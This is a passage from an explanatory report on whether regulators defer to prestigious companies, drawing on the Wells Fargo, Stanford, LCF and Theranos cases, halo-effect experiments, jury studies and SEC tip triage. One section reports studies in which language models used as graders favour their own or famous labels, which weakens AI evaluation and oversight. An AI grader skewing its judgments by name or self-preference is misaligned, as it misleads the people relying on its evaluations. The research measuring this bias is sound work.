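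The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020) reports that examiners said the bank's "historically solid reputation" had given them confidence in its explanation for the rise in complaints and in its corrective actions. They also said the executives' answers had seemed reasonable and unrehearsed. This is a more direct admission of deference than anything in the Wirecard record, though the examiners made it after the scandal, when they had every reason to look for excuses.

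The retail chief's answer could have been true. A bank that welcomes complaints will receive more of them, and a low number might only mean that employees are afraid to speak. But the examiners could have tested her explanation by sampling the sales complaints, asking the employees what had happened, and checking whether customers had agreed to the accounts. Later in 2010 they reviewed 14 hotline cases and found nothing wrong with how the bank had handled them, but those cases covered all kinds of misconduct, so the examiners could learn little about sales from them.

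By September 2010 the examiners had linked the complaints to the bank's sales incentives. They wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks of selling eight products to each household. So they didn't fully trust the bank, but they didn't follow up their suspicion. They planned to test the incentive schemes in 2011 and again in 2013, but dropped the testing both times. After the 2013 examination they told the bank that they had found no feature of its pay scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. They based this on a "high level" review that included a presentation from the bank, and hadn't tested any of the employees' allegations.

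By the time that letter went out in January 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* had published two articles about the pressure on Wells Fargo's staff. OCC officials told the Treasury auditors that the press often gets such stories wrong and that the agency rarely changes its plans because of them. The bank said it had dismissed 30 employees, which the examiners thought trivial in a workforce of about 200,000. In 2020 the OCC alleged that the retail division had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales-related misconduct. The bank admitted that some of its leaders had played down the problem during examinations in 2015.

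Deception by the bank doesn't fully excuse the examiners, because they already had the hotline figures when they accepted the explanation. But reputation was only one of five reasons they gave the Treasury Office of Inspector General. They also said that:

- the OCC directed its effort to the highest risks, and nobody thought that ordinary deposit accounts could bring down a bank;
- two legal orders after the financial crisis had taken up much of the team's time;
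- the team that checked compliance was short of staff;
- the agency set its examination plans 6 to 18 months ahead and found them hard to change.

These explanations fit the dropped tests better than reputation does. The OCC also kept poor track of warnings. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its customer assistance group passed 14 whistleblower cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices to the large-bank division, which had no documents on file for eight. Reputation probably mattered most at the meeting in January 2010, when the examiners had an accusation and an explanation and had to decide whether to check. After that, a bank with a worse reputation might also have escaped attention for a while, because the agency had other work to do.

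The OCC finally examined Wells Fargo's sales practices in 2015 and demanded changes that year. In September 2016, it fined the bank $35 million and ordered it to compensate customers.

### Stanford: suspected from the start

Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, sold certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua. These pay a set rate of interest on money left with a bank for a fixed period. Stanford offered unusually high rates and claimed the bank could pay them because its investments did so well. The business was a Ponzi scheme of about $7 billion, and a court convicted him in 2012.

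The most important warnings came from the SEC's own examiners in Fort Worth. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2010), the Fort Worth office had known since 1997 that Stanford was probably running a Ponzi scheme, two years after his American investment firm registered with the agency. InvestmentNews' *Allen Stanford slipped through SEC's suspicions for eight years* (2010) reported that the examiners judged his claimed returns highly unlikely after each of four reviews. Yet the SEC's enforcement staff didn't seriously investigate him until 2005.

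The examiners weren't fooled by the prestige Stanford cultivated, though his wealth may have impressed his customers. The examiners understood the evidence and reached the right conclusion several times. Their warning failed when they escalated it to lawyers, who had the authority to open a case and chose not to.

Kotz, whose office also investigated this failure, blamed much of it on incentives. Senior officials in Fort Worth believed that the SEC judged them by the number of cases they brought, so they discouraged complex cases that might take years. A case against Stanford looked unpromising by that measure because his bank's records were in Antigua. When the enforcement staff did open an investigation, they asked the SEC's international office for help getting the records. They also sent questionnaires to investors in May 2005, hoping to find a clear false statement by Stanford. A former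 Stanford adviser told the SEC Office of Inspector General that the questionnaires had worried investors, but the SEC did not sue until February 2009, two months after Madoff confessed.

One SEC official also had a possible conflict of interest. *SEC Missed Chances to Snare Stanford, IG Says* (2010), a news story reposted by the Stanford International Victims Group, reported that a former head of enforcement in Fort Worth who had helped quash several inquiries into Stanford later sought to represent him. Kotz referred the matter to the bar associations in Texas and Washington. This raises the possibility of regulatory capture, but the official's later attempt to work for Stanford does not prove why he made his earlier decisions.

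Hiding Stanford's name would probably have made little difference. The enforcement lawyers would have seen the same hard case against an offshore bank, and their managers would have wanted easier ones.

### A licence in place of a reputation

London Capital & Finance (LCF) had no prestigious reputation to protect it. It sold "mini-bonds", which were loans from ordinary savers to the company, and said it lent the money to businesses. When it collapsed in January 2019, more than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million, according to *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision*, the British government's announcement of an official inquiry's findings.

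The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, had authorised LCF to carry out certain activities. Issuing the mini-bonds largely fell outside the FCA's rules, but LCF could truthfully advertise its FCA authorisation. This made the bonds look much safer than they were. British regulators call this a halo effect.

The FCA received several warnings about LCF. A financial adviser wrote to it in November 2015, and members of the public phoned its contact centre, some to ask whether the firm was genuine and others because they suspected a scam. Staff sometimes reassured callers that the FCA had authorised the firm, and often didn't pass their concerns to the supervisors who could have acted. The retired judge Elizabeth Gloster (2020) concluded in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* that the FCA had not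 supervised LCF effectively. The FCA accepted all nine of the recommendations she addressed to it.

The contact centre's staff gave LCF's standing too much weight, but that standing came from the FCA's own register. Their reasoning was circular. When callers doubted whether the FCA should have authorised a firm, staff told them the firm must be sound because the FCA had authorised it. Madoff's investors made a similar mistake when they took comfort from the SEC's examinations. An agency could repeat this error with thousands of obscure firms, even if its staff were unimpressed by fame.

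Even a good response might not have saved all the money. Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report* quotes Gloster as saying only that it was "at the least, possible" that a better FCA would have prevented LCF from raising so much.

### An inspection at Theranos

Theranos was much more prestigious than LCF. The Californian start-up claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its directors included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. The pharmacy chain Walgreens opened Theranos testing centres in its stores, even though Theranos had refused to let a Walgreens consultant inspect its laboratory properly. Walgreens was a business partner, not an overseer, and it also feared losing the technology to a competitor.

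In September 2015, Erika Cheung, a former Theranos laboratory worker, wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. She reported that the company's devices often failed quality checks and that staff discarded inconvenient data to make them pass. CMS inspectors arrived that month, before the *Wall Street Journal* published its first critical article in October. In January 2016, the agency told Theranos that its laboratory's problems put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it moved to revoke the laboratory's licence.

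Cheung knew which records would support her account, and the inspectors had the legal power to enter the laboratory and read them. They also had written quality-control standards for every laboratory, so they didn't need to decide whether Theranos's founder was a genius or a fraud. Theranos's directors knew far less about blood testing than the inspectors, and the directors' eminence was no evidence that the machines worked.

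Most of what the public knows about Theranos comes from journalists and court cases, because there has been no official inquiry into its overseers comparable to those on Madoff or Wirecard. The inspectors may have felt some pressure from the company's reputation that they never described, but they still went to the laboratory and checked.

### What the five cases have in common

The table sets the evidence of deference beside the other causes.

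| Case | Deference to standing | How overseers handled the warnings | Expertise gap | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | Probable, especially in 2019 | FREP and BaFin relied on each other; FREP never contacted the whistleblower | Small on accounting | Limited powers; possible political influence |
| Wells Fargo | Admitted by examiners | Examiners didn't test complaints; many files held no documents | Little guidance on sales incentives | Competing priorities; misleading answers from the bank |
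| Stanford | Little sign of it | Enforcement staff didn't pursue the examiners' findings | Small among examiners | Pressure to bring quick cases; records abroad; possible conflict of interest |
| LCF | To the FCA's own authorisation, not to fame | Contact-centre staff reassured callers and often didn't escalate | Large in the contact centre | Bonds largely outside the FCA's rules |
| Theranos | Likely among partners, no sign among inspectors | CMS inspected within weeks | Small among inspectors | Does not apply, as the inspection worked |

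Overseers could fail without being swayed by prestige. The SEC neglected a man its examiners distrusted, and the FCA neglected warnings about a firm that few people had heard of. Prestige didn't guarantee failure either, since CMS acted on a complaint about one of the most admired start-ups in America. An overseer that did not defer to prestige at all would still lose warnings if nobody had to record them, or if the people who understood them couldn't make anyone else act.

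Where deference did harm, the company had already given officials an explanation, and no rule required them to look further. The Wells Fargo examiners could accept the retail chief's answer, and FREP could close its file based on an unsigned note. The CMS inspectors had much less freedom to accept the company's account, because their job was to compare the laboratory's records with a standard. A routine duty to check may therefore keep an overseer from deferring to a famous company, even if its staff are impressed by it. But the evidence for this is mostly a single success, and Cheung's warning was also unusually easy to check.

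### The problem with studying scandals

Inquiries like these can't show how often deference does harm, because governments commission them after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers receive 1,000 credible warnings about famous companies and 1,000 about obscure ones, and wrongly drop 100 of each. Fame then makes no difference to whether they drop a warning. But if 20 of the mistakes about famous companies and two of those about obscure companies cause losses large enough for a public inquiry, 20 of the 22 inquiries will involve a famous company. Someone who read them all might wrongly conclude that fame had protected those companies.

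A good reputation helps a fraudster raise money, so the largest financial frauds would probably tend to involve well-regarded people even if reputation had no influence on officials. Inquiries also leave out the warnings about admired companies that officials rightly dismissed. For every email like the one FREP received about Wirecard, there may have been many that were just as confident and entirely wrong.

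The bias could also run the other way. If officials trust a company so completely that its misconduct never comes to light, nobody will hold an inquiry into it. The Theranos case doesn't solve the problem, because it is also a famous scandal. The many routine inspections that followed up a tip and found a minor fault attract no attention.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. ESMA's reviewers recognised this risk and challenged one another about it while they worked, but they still knew that the €1.9 billion was missing.

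To measure how often deference does harm, a researcher would need to start with warnings as they arrived, including those that later proved false. They could then compare equally detailed warnings about famous and unknown companies to see which ones the overseer checked.

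## What do experiments show about the effect of a famous name?

To isolate the effect of a name, a researcher has to change the name and keep the evidence the same. Inquiries into scandals can't do that, but psychologists and economists have done it in experiments on people, and other researchers now do it with AI models that grade text. Most of these experimenters asked for opinions about quality, whereas an investigator has to decide whether an accusation is true and can look for more evidence.

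### A likeable teacher and his accent

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying ratings of military men. An early handbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) Ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with ratings of flying ability, a much more specialised skill. The judges had apparently let their overall impression of each man influence their ratings of specific traits. But correlations can't prove this, because bright cadets might really have been fitter and better at flying.

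Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided the problem by changing the overall impression themselves. They showed 118 students at the University of Michigan one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview and cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

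Most students who saw the warm interview also found the instructor's looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but hardly anyone in the second group did. The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson played the tapes without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both tapes.

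The students didn't notice this effect. When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said no, and some kept denying it heatedly in later conversations. Other students who had seen the cold interview got the influence backwards, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Warmth is different from prestige, and whether an accent is pleasant is a matter of taste. A general impression has much less room to affect an investigator's judgment of whether a bank account exists. The students' lack of insight probably carries over better to investigators, since training in how to read accounts or test software doesn't teach people to observe their own reasoning. If so, an official's assurance that a company's name made no difference is weak evidence, and an admission that it did is less reliable too. The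 Wells Fargo examiners who said that the bank's reputation had given them confidence may have been right, but they may also have been guessing at their reasons years later.

### One manuscript under two names and none

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of fame on specialists doing their usual work. The experiment used a finance paper written by two researchers at the same university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both were also on the team that ran the experiment. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports.

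Reviewers who accept an invitation because they admire the author could be unusually generous. To avoid this, Huber and colleagues based their main comparison on 313 reviewers whose invitations didn't name an author. If these reviewers were shown an author's name, they saw it only when they opened the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
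|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The remaining reviewers recommended a major revision. This was also a good result, because the journal had recently published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision.

Reviewers in Huber and colleagues' experiment both favoured the laureate, Smith, and penalised the unknown researcher, Inoua. Compared with the group that saw no name, Smith's name cut rejections by about 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised them by about 17. Without that group, Huber and colleagues would have known that 43 points separated the two authors, but not whether the gap came from favouring one, penalising the other, or both. Reviewers may also have taken the names as signs of ethnic origin, so some of the penalty could have had nothing to do with obscurity.

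An agency that trusts famous companies too much needs to check them more, whereas one that is too suspicious of unknown companies may already be checking the famous ones properly. However, reviews of the anonymous version don't establish the right answer, because nobody knows how good the paper really was and reviewers who see no name can also be wrong.

The reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for whether its data supported its conclusions and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. They could judge both from the paper itself. Smith's track record may have justified some of the 26-point difference, since the reviewers couldn't repeat every calculation, but it is unlikely to justify all of it.

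The name swayed the reviewers even though all of them had published in finance journals. They knew their reports would be used in a study of peer review, though not how the experiment worked, and this may have made them more careful than usual. But they had no power to demand records or question the authors, and a reviewer who wrongly praises a paper faces almost no consequences. Opinion was also evenly split when the paper had no name on it, so a name could easily shift it. A name would have less influence on how people judge a detailed warning with log files attached.

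In AI oversight, the closest counterpart to these reviewers is an evaluator reading a developer's own safety report. A warning is different because the famous party is the accused, and the accuser is often unknown. If both biases carried over, an official who received a junior employee's warning about an admired lab would discount it both because they thought too well of the lab and because they thought too little of the employee. Huber and colleagues didn't test this, but it resembles what happened to the short sellers and whistleblowers who doubted Wirecard.

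Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named a famous author. In two further groups, the invitation named either Smith or Inoua. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua and 31% when it named nobody. Officials might likewise be more willing to open a file on a famous company but slower to believe its contents.

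### Employers on trial

Court cases are closer to an overseer's work because somebody has to decide whether a company did wrong. McDonnell and King (2018), in *Order in the Court*, collected 556 jury verdicts from 1998 to 2008 in discrimination suits by employees against large American companies. They measured each company's standing by its score in a *Fortune* magazine survey, in which executives, directors and analysts rate how much they admire the companies in their industry. They did not assign standing at random, so this was not an experiment, but they adjusted statistically for each company's size, profitability and industry, the number of people suing, the kind of discrimination and several other differences.

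A company whose standing was one standard deviation above average was about 10% less likely to lose than one whose standing was one standard deviation below. (Standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) But when a jury found a company liable, high standing increased punitive damages, the part of an award meant to punish the company rather than compensate the employee. The model predicted punitive damages of about $3.1 million for a company with high standing and $1.3 million for one with low standing.

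McDonnell and King attribute both results to jurors' expectations. Jurors expect an admired company to behave well, which helps it while the facts are in doubt. Once they decide it has broken the law, they feel betrayed and punish it more, which McDonnell and King call a "halo tax". A place on *Fortune*'s list of the best companies to work for had no detectable effect on whether a company lost, but it increased the damages. Jurors may not have known about the list until the employee's lawyers used it to show hypocrisy.

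The evidence on liability is weaker than the evidence on punishment. Before any adjustment, the correlation between a company's standing and losing its case was −0.07, too weak to rule out chance in a sample of this size. The correlation between a company's size and losing was twice as strong. The finding on standing therefore depends on the statistical adjustments, which didn't account for the skill of each side's lawyers or the strength of the evidence.

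Companies can also settle cases they expect to lose. McDonnell and King found no sign that admired companies settled more often. But an admired company could settle as many cases as its rivals and be better at picking the ones it would probably lose. Its remaining cases would then be easier to win, even if its standing had no effect on the jurors.

McDonnell and King's numbers don't fit well with their conclusion that discrimination trials strongly favour prestigious companies. A company with high standing is slightly more likely to win than one with low standing, but faces more than twice the punitive damages if it loses, so its expected punitive damages per trial are about twice as high. Prestige would be a much larger advantage at an agency that drops cases early, because the halo tax falls only on companies found to be at fault, and a company whose case is closed at triage benefits from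 its standing without facing that penalty.

Jurors differ from investigators in ways that could push the effect in either direction. Jurors are laypeople, and most will never judge another discrimination case, so an experienced official might be less swayed by a company's reputation. But jurors hear a lawyer argue against the company for days, whereas an official may hear only the company's explanation. McDonnell and King mention two earlier studies of people who judge others for a living. Kim (2012) found that high standing eased regulators' concerns about a company whose products had recently failed, and Kim and King (2014) found that baseball umpires favoured high-status pitchers. Umpires have a written rule, long practice and a clear view of the ball, so training and rules don't always remove the effect.

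The effect of prestige on regulators is harder to separate from the effect of influence. Large, admired companies tend to have more lobbyists, have better lawyers and employ more former officials, any of which might explain gentle treatment. McDonnell and King didn't measure lobbying, but it is an unlikely explanation for their results because lobbyists don't meet jurors. In securities enforcement, lobbying would be a serious rival explanation, so any comparison of famous and obscure companies would also have to match them for size and lobbying spending.

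### AI models that grade other models

Organisations that test AI systems now use language models to grade many of the systems' answers, because there are too many for people to read. If the grading model's input includes the developer's name, that name might affect the results without any official being involved.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write short blog posts on ten titles. The same three models then judged all thirty posts with no labels, with true labels, and with the labels switched in two ways. Posts generally did better when labeled "Claude" and worse when labeled "Gemini", whichever model wrote them. For example, Claude chose its own post as the best 60% of the time when the posts had true labels, but only 18% of the time when its posts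 were labeled "Gemini".

Switching labels changed the share of "best" votes by up to 50 percentage points, but changed ratings of specific qualities, such as coherence, by no more than 12 points out of 100. This gap isn't surprising, because a slight preference is enough to change the winner when two posts are almost equally good. If an evaluator ranks models by choosing the better of two answers, a fairly small bias could therefore change the ranking a lot.

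A model that prefers its own developer's name might be favouring itself rather than deferring to a famous brand. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference without using brand names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and then to rate one another's choices for qualities such as originality and coherence. They labelled each set either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and all ten models showed the effect. Which model had actually made the selection had no detectable effect on the ratings.

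So self-preference probably explains some of the apparent brand prestige in the blog experiment. It can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT and Gemini also favoured posts with Claude's name on them. Self-preference gives evaluators a separate reason not to let one developer's model grade that developer's other models.

The newest evidence suggests smaller and less consistent effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to grade the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude", and collected 10,944 grades. The labels moved average grades by at most about 0.3 points. Compared with a neutral filename, a rival's name raised Claude's grades by 0.28 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.18. The largest change Saraf and colleagues found would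 be 1.2 points on this scale. Newer models may be less sensitive to labels, though the tasks differed too much to be sure.

But the label had larger effects on some documents than the small averages suggest. Claude gave an economics exam answer 0.75 points more under its own name than under its rivals' names, and gave a book extract 0.56 points less. Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 AI-written texts. Consistent preferences for certain labels explained only about a fifth of the label-related variation in Claude's grades, and a little over three-fifths for the other two models. The rest depended on the text. So an evaluator couldn't fix the problem by subtracting a fixed amount for each developer's name. Asking the same model many times wouldn't help either, because repetition averages out random variation but not the effect of the label.

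### Famous universities and AI reviewers

A university's name is closer to what people usually mean by prestige. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models score 252 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper to eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones without changing the text. Most pairs of scores were identical, but when they differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities more often. The largest gap came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which gave the higher score to the highly ranked university in about 25% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in about 7%. Some models gave the university as a reason, including one that wrote, "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign."

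Macharla Vasu and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind the printed score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one. If it gives a 6 a probability of 60% and a 7 a probability of 40%, it prints 6, but its average is 6.4. A more prestigious name might raise that average to 6.45 and leave the printed score at 6. For accepted papers, one small model, Ministral 8B, printed a higher score for the prestigious university in only 4% of comparisons, but its average was higher in 69%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias. The 69% shows how consistent the preference was, not how large, because even a difference of 0.01 counted as higher. The bias matters mainly for papers close to the line between two scores.

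*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in one model, GPT-4o-mini, using 402,500 responses about ten published papers. It compared Harvard and Stanford with two little-known public universities in the same states. A less prestigious university lowered quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a specialist reviewer. It also increased how often the reviewer recommended rejection, from 6.7% to 7.2%.

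These effects are much smaller than the 43-point gap between Smith and Inoua, but that doesn't show that AI reviewers are fairer than human ones. Nobel laureates are much rarer than Harvard affiliates, and Howell and colleagues used papers that had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection under any name. They also didn't ask people to review the same papers. The model recommended rejection less often when a paper had any author's details on it than when it had none, whereas Huber and colleagues' human reviewers were harsher on Inoua than on an anonymous author.

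A model that grades safety tests often answers a narrower question than whether a text is good, such as whether an answer contains working instructions for a cyberattack. A developer's name should have little effect on that judgment. The name could matter more when the standard is vague, as when an evaluator asks a model how convincing a developer's safety argument is, or an agency asks one how seriously to take a tip. None of these five teams gave a model an accusation against a named company. An agency that wanted to use a model for triage could easily test whether the name matters by running its old tips through the model twice, once with the real company's name and once with an obscure one.

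## How are tips sorted, and how much should reputation count?

A company's name probably influences officials most when they have little time to look at anything else, which at the SEC is soon after a tip arrives. The agency has built a central system for tips since the Madoff scandal, and it publishes enough about that system to show roughly how much attention each tip can get.

### From the inbox to an investigator

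In 2010 the SEC set up an Office of Market Intelligence in its enforcement division to collect and sort tips, which here include tips from the public, investor complaints and referrals from other agencies. Compliance Week reported that the office would start with about 30 people and that the MITRE Corporation was helping to build a shared workflow for everyone at the SEC who handled tips. According to Ponzitracker's *SEC Unveils System Designed to Catch the Next Madoff*, 2,300 employees could read and add to entries after the system opened in 2011. In principle, examiners in New York can now learn from the system, rather than from the target, that Washington is examining the same person.

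According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), whistleblowers file tips online, by post or by fax, and the tips go into a central system. The Office of Market Intelligence reads every tip that alleges a possible breach of securities law. At least two attorneys evaluate each one, according to a whistleblower law firm's article in the National Law Review (2025). They send investors' personal disputes to the office that helps investors, may pass matters that belong elsewhere to another agency, and forward tips that need specialist knowledge to a division that has it.

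When the office thinks a tip may deserve an investigation, it assigns the tip to a regional office, a specialist unit or a group at headquarters. If investigators are already working on the matter, the tip generally goes to them. They may still close the case, and senders shouldn't expect to hear what happened, because the SEC keeps its investigations confidential. Confidentiality protects innocent companies from rumours, but a sender who hears nothing can't correct an official who has misunderstood the tip.

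The office favours tips that are "specific, credible, and timely" and come with documents. It is more likely to pursue a tip that names the people involved or gives examples of fraudulent transactions than one that makes a general claim. The accused company's reputation isn't one of the published criteria, but it could easily influence whether a tip seems credible. An official who can't imagine a company committing fraud may call the tip implausible without noticing that the company's reputation led them to that judgement.

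A central system also depends on people using it. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program* (2021) made five recommendations. During the audit, a problem surfaced with the SEC's ombudsman, who helps the public deal with the agency. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges* (2022), the ombudsman had told about 300 investors to file fraud claims themselves instead of logging the claims as the rules required.

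Staff can also overlook a tip after it enters the system. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC’s Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*, an article on an advocacy site, describes a claimant who filed correctly but whose tip went unreviewed. The SEC denied the claimant an award. The claimant argued that staff should have searched the system before and during their investigation, and that the overlap between the tips and the eventual case showed they had used the information. Neither this failure nor the ombudsman's seems related to the target's prestige.

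### How long an attorney can spend on a tip

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before (SEC, 2026). About 27,000 came from people who filed as whistleblowers, and two of them sent about 12,000 of those, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two had sent over 14,000 in fiscal 2024.

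The tips from these two people obscure a rise in tips from everyone else. The law firm Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* points out that everyone else sent about 11,000 whistleblower tips in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025 they sent about 15,000, an increase of over a third. The number of tips can also jump within months. Arizent's *SEC saw concern over COVID-19-related fraud skyrocket* reported that the office sorted about 16,000 tips between mid-March and the end of September 2020, roughly 71% more than in the same period a year earlier.

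Whistleblower tips to the SEC rose from about 3,000 in fiscal 2012 to over 18,000 in fiscal 2023, but the number of people sorting tips has grown much more slowly. Ponzitracker reported 41 staff at the Office of Market Intelligence in 2011. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the SEC (2024) listed 42 permanent staff there, including 22 attorneys, and two more attorneys on temporary assignment.

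If 24 attorneys each worked 1,800 hours a year and two of them read each tip sent in fiscal 2025, they would have about 24 minutes per reading, with no time for other work. This estimate is rough because staffing may have changed since 2024, accountants and market specialists share the work, and an attorney can handle one of many near-identical messages in seconds. But 24 minutes isn't long enough to understand a difficult accusation about options trading, let alone test it.

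Most tips also don't lead to enforcement. The SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, which is fewer than one per 100 tips even if a tip had prompted every action. It also closed 1,095 matters after investigating possible violations. An official who sets a tip aside will usually be right, and will rarely find out about the exceptions. That makes shortcuts tempting. The target's name is one of the easiest to use, because an official can read it in a second and may already have an opinion about the company.

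It is unclear whether the SEC's staff use the name this way today. The agency's annual whistleblower reports break tips down by type of allegation and country of origin, but not by the target's size or fame.

### What rewards change

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower awards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If someone's information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If several people qualify, they share the award. The money comes from a fund of lawbreakers' penalties, so it doesn't reduce what victims recover. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people.

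The rewards give insiders a reason to accept the risk of reporting their employer, and they can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer. According to the SEC, about 60% of the people who received awards in fiscal 2021 were current or former insiders. More than three-quarters of those insiders had first raised the problem internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. But these figures cover only successful tips, and some of the insiders would surely have come forward without a reward.

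Outsiders can also earn awards if their analysis of public information reveals something the SEC could not reasonably have seen in it. Eight awards in fiscal 2021, including one of $110 million, relied at least partly on such analysis. The SEC's New York staff distrusted Markopolos partly because he had mentioned a bounty, but the law now encourages analysts like him to seek awards.

Under SEC rules, a whistleblower can earn a larger share for providing more significant information, helping investigators, or also reporting internally. The agency can reduce the share of someone who waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement.

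Rewards also attract opportunists. In September 2021 the SEC barred two people from its whistleblower programme for submitting hundreds of frivolous award applications each, and it barred five more in fiscal 2025. These applications were claims for a share of the money from finished cases, not new tips, but they still took up lawyers' time.

Because an award is a percentage of what the SEC collects, a tip about a rich company can pay far more than an equally good tip about a poor one. One whistleblower who qualified in fiscal 2025 received no payment with the final order because the SEC had collected nothing. The scheme probably draws tips towards large companies that can pay, many of them well known. Some of those tips will be sound and others baseless, so officials can't assume that a tip about a famous company is less reliable.

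### How a tip should change an official's mind

In the example of the two letters about log files, the charge had about a 51% chance of being true for the start-up and 17% for the company with a long clean record. Those figures come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to understand by counting companies. The chance that a tip is right is the share of companies facing such a tip that really have the problem.

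In an example with invented numbers, there are 10,000 ordinary companies and 10,000 prestigious ones. Serious breaches occur at 5% of the ordinary companies and 1% of the prestigious ones. In both groups, 40% of breaches lead somebody to send a detailed tip, and 2% of companies without a breach are the subject of an equally detailed but mistaken tip. A detailed tip is therefore 20 times as likely at a company with a breach as at one without.

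| | Ordinary companies | Prestigious companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Companies with a serious breach | 500 | 100 |
| Correct detailed tips | 200 | 40 |
| Mistaken detailed tips | 190 | 198 |
| Chance that a detailed tip is right | 200 of 390, or 51% | 40 of 238, or 17% |

Reputation can be a fair shortcut, but the tip has raised the chance of a breach at a prestigious company from 1% to 17%. An official who still treats the company as a 1% risk has in effect ignored the tip.

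The table also shows why experience can mislead officials. In this example, about five in six detailed tips about prestigious companies are mistaken. An official who dismissed them all would usually be right and could easily conclude that such tips are worthless, while missing 40 real breaches.

### Counting a good name twice

As in the example of the letters, an official might decide that a company like that wouldn't do such a thing, and so treat the tip as only twice as likely if the breach is real as if it isn't. The 17% chance that the breach is real then falls to about 2%.

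The 2% would be justified only if innocent prestigious companies attracted 1,980 mistaken detailed tips instead of 198, and the official has no evidence of that. The official doubts the tip because these companies rarely break the rules, but starting from 1% instead of 5% already accounts for that, so the official is counting reputation twice.

A company's fame can still justify discounting a tip if it increases mistaken tips by a larger factor than correct ones. If awards and publicity tripled the number of mistaken detailed tips about prestigious companies from 198 to 594, while correct ones stayed at 40, the chance that a tip is right would fall from 17% to about 6%. But large companies also have more employees who might notice a breach, and awards encourage them to report it. If fame doubled both kinds of tip, the chance would stay at 17%. An agency therefore needs evidence that mistaken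 tips increase by a larger factor before it applies a discount.

Officials can also have good reasons, unrelated to the target's reputation, to doubt a tip. The sender may have misread an accounting rule or cited a document that doesn't exist, which would weaken a tip about any company. But "they have excellent people" is unrelated to the quality of the tip, and officials should already have included it in their starting estimate.

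### What a clean inspection is worth

Officials often base their low starting estimate for a prestigious company on past inspections that found nothing. They can also count companies to work out how much weight those inspections deserve.

Of the 10,000 ordinary companies in the earlier example, 500 have a serious breach. Suppose inspectors check each company's claims against records from banks, exchanges or customers, and this exposes nine breaches in ten. The 9,500 innocent companies pass, and so do 50 guilty ones. A company that passes has about a 0.5% chance of having a breach. A detailed tip about such a company raises that chance to about 10%.

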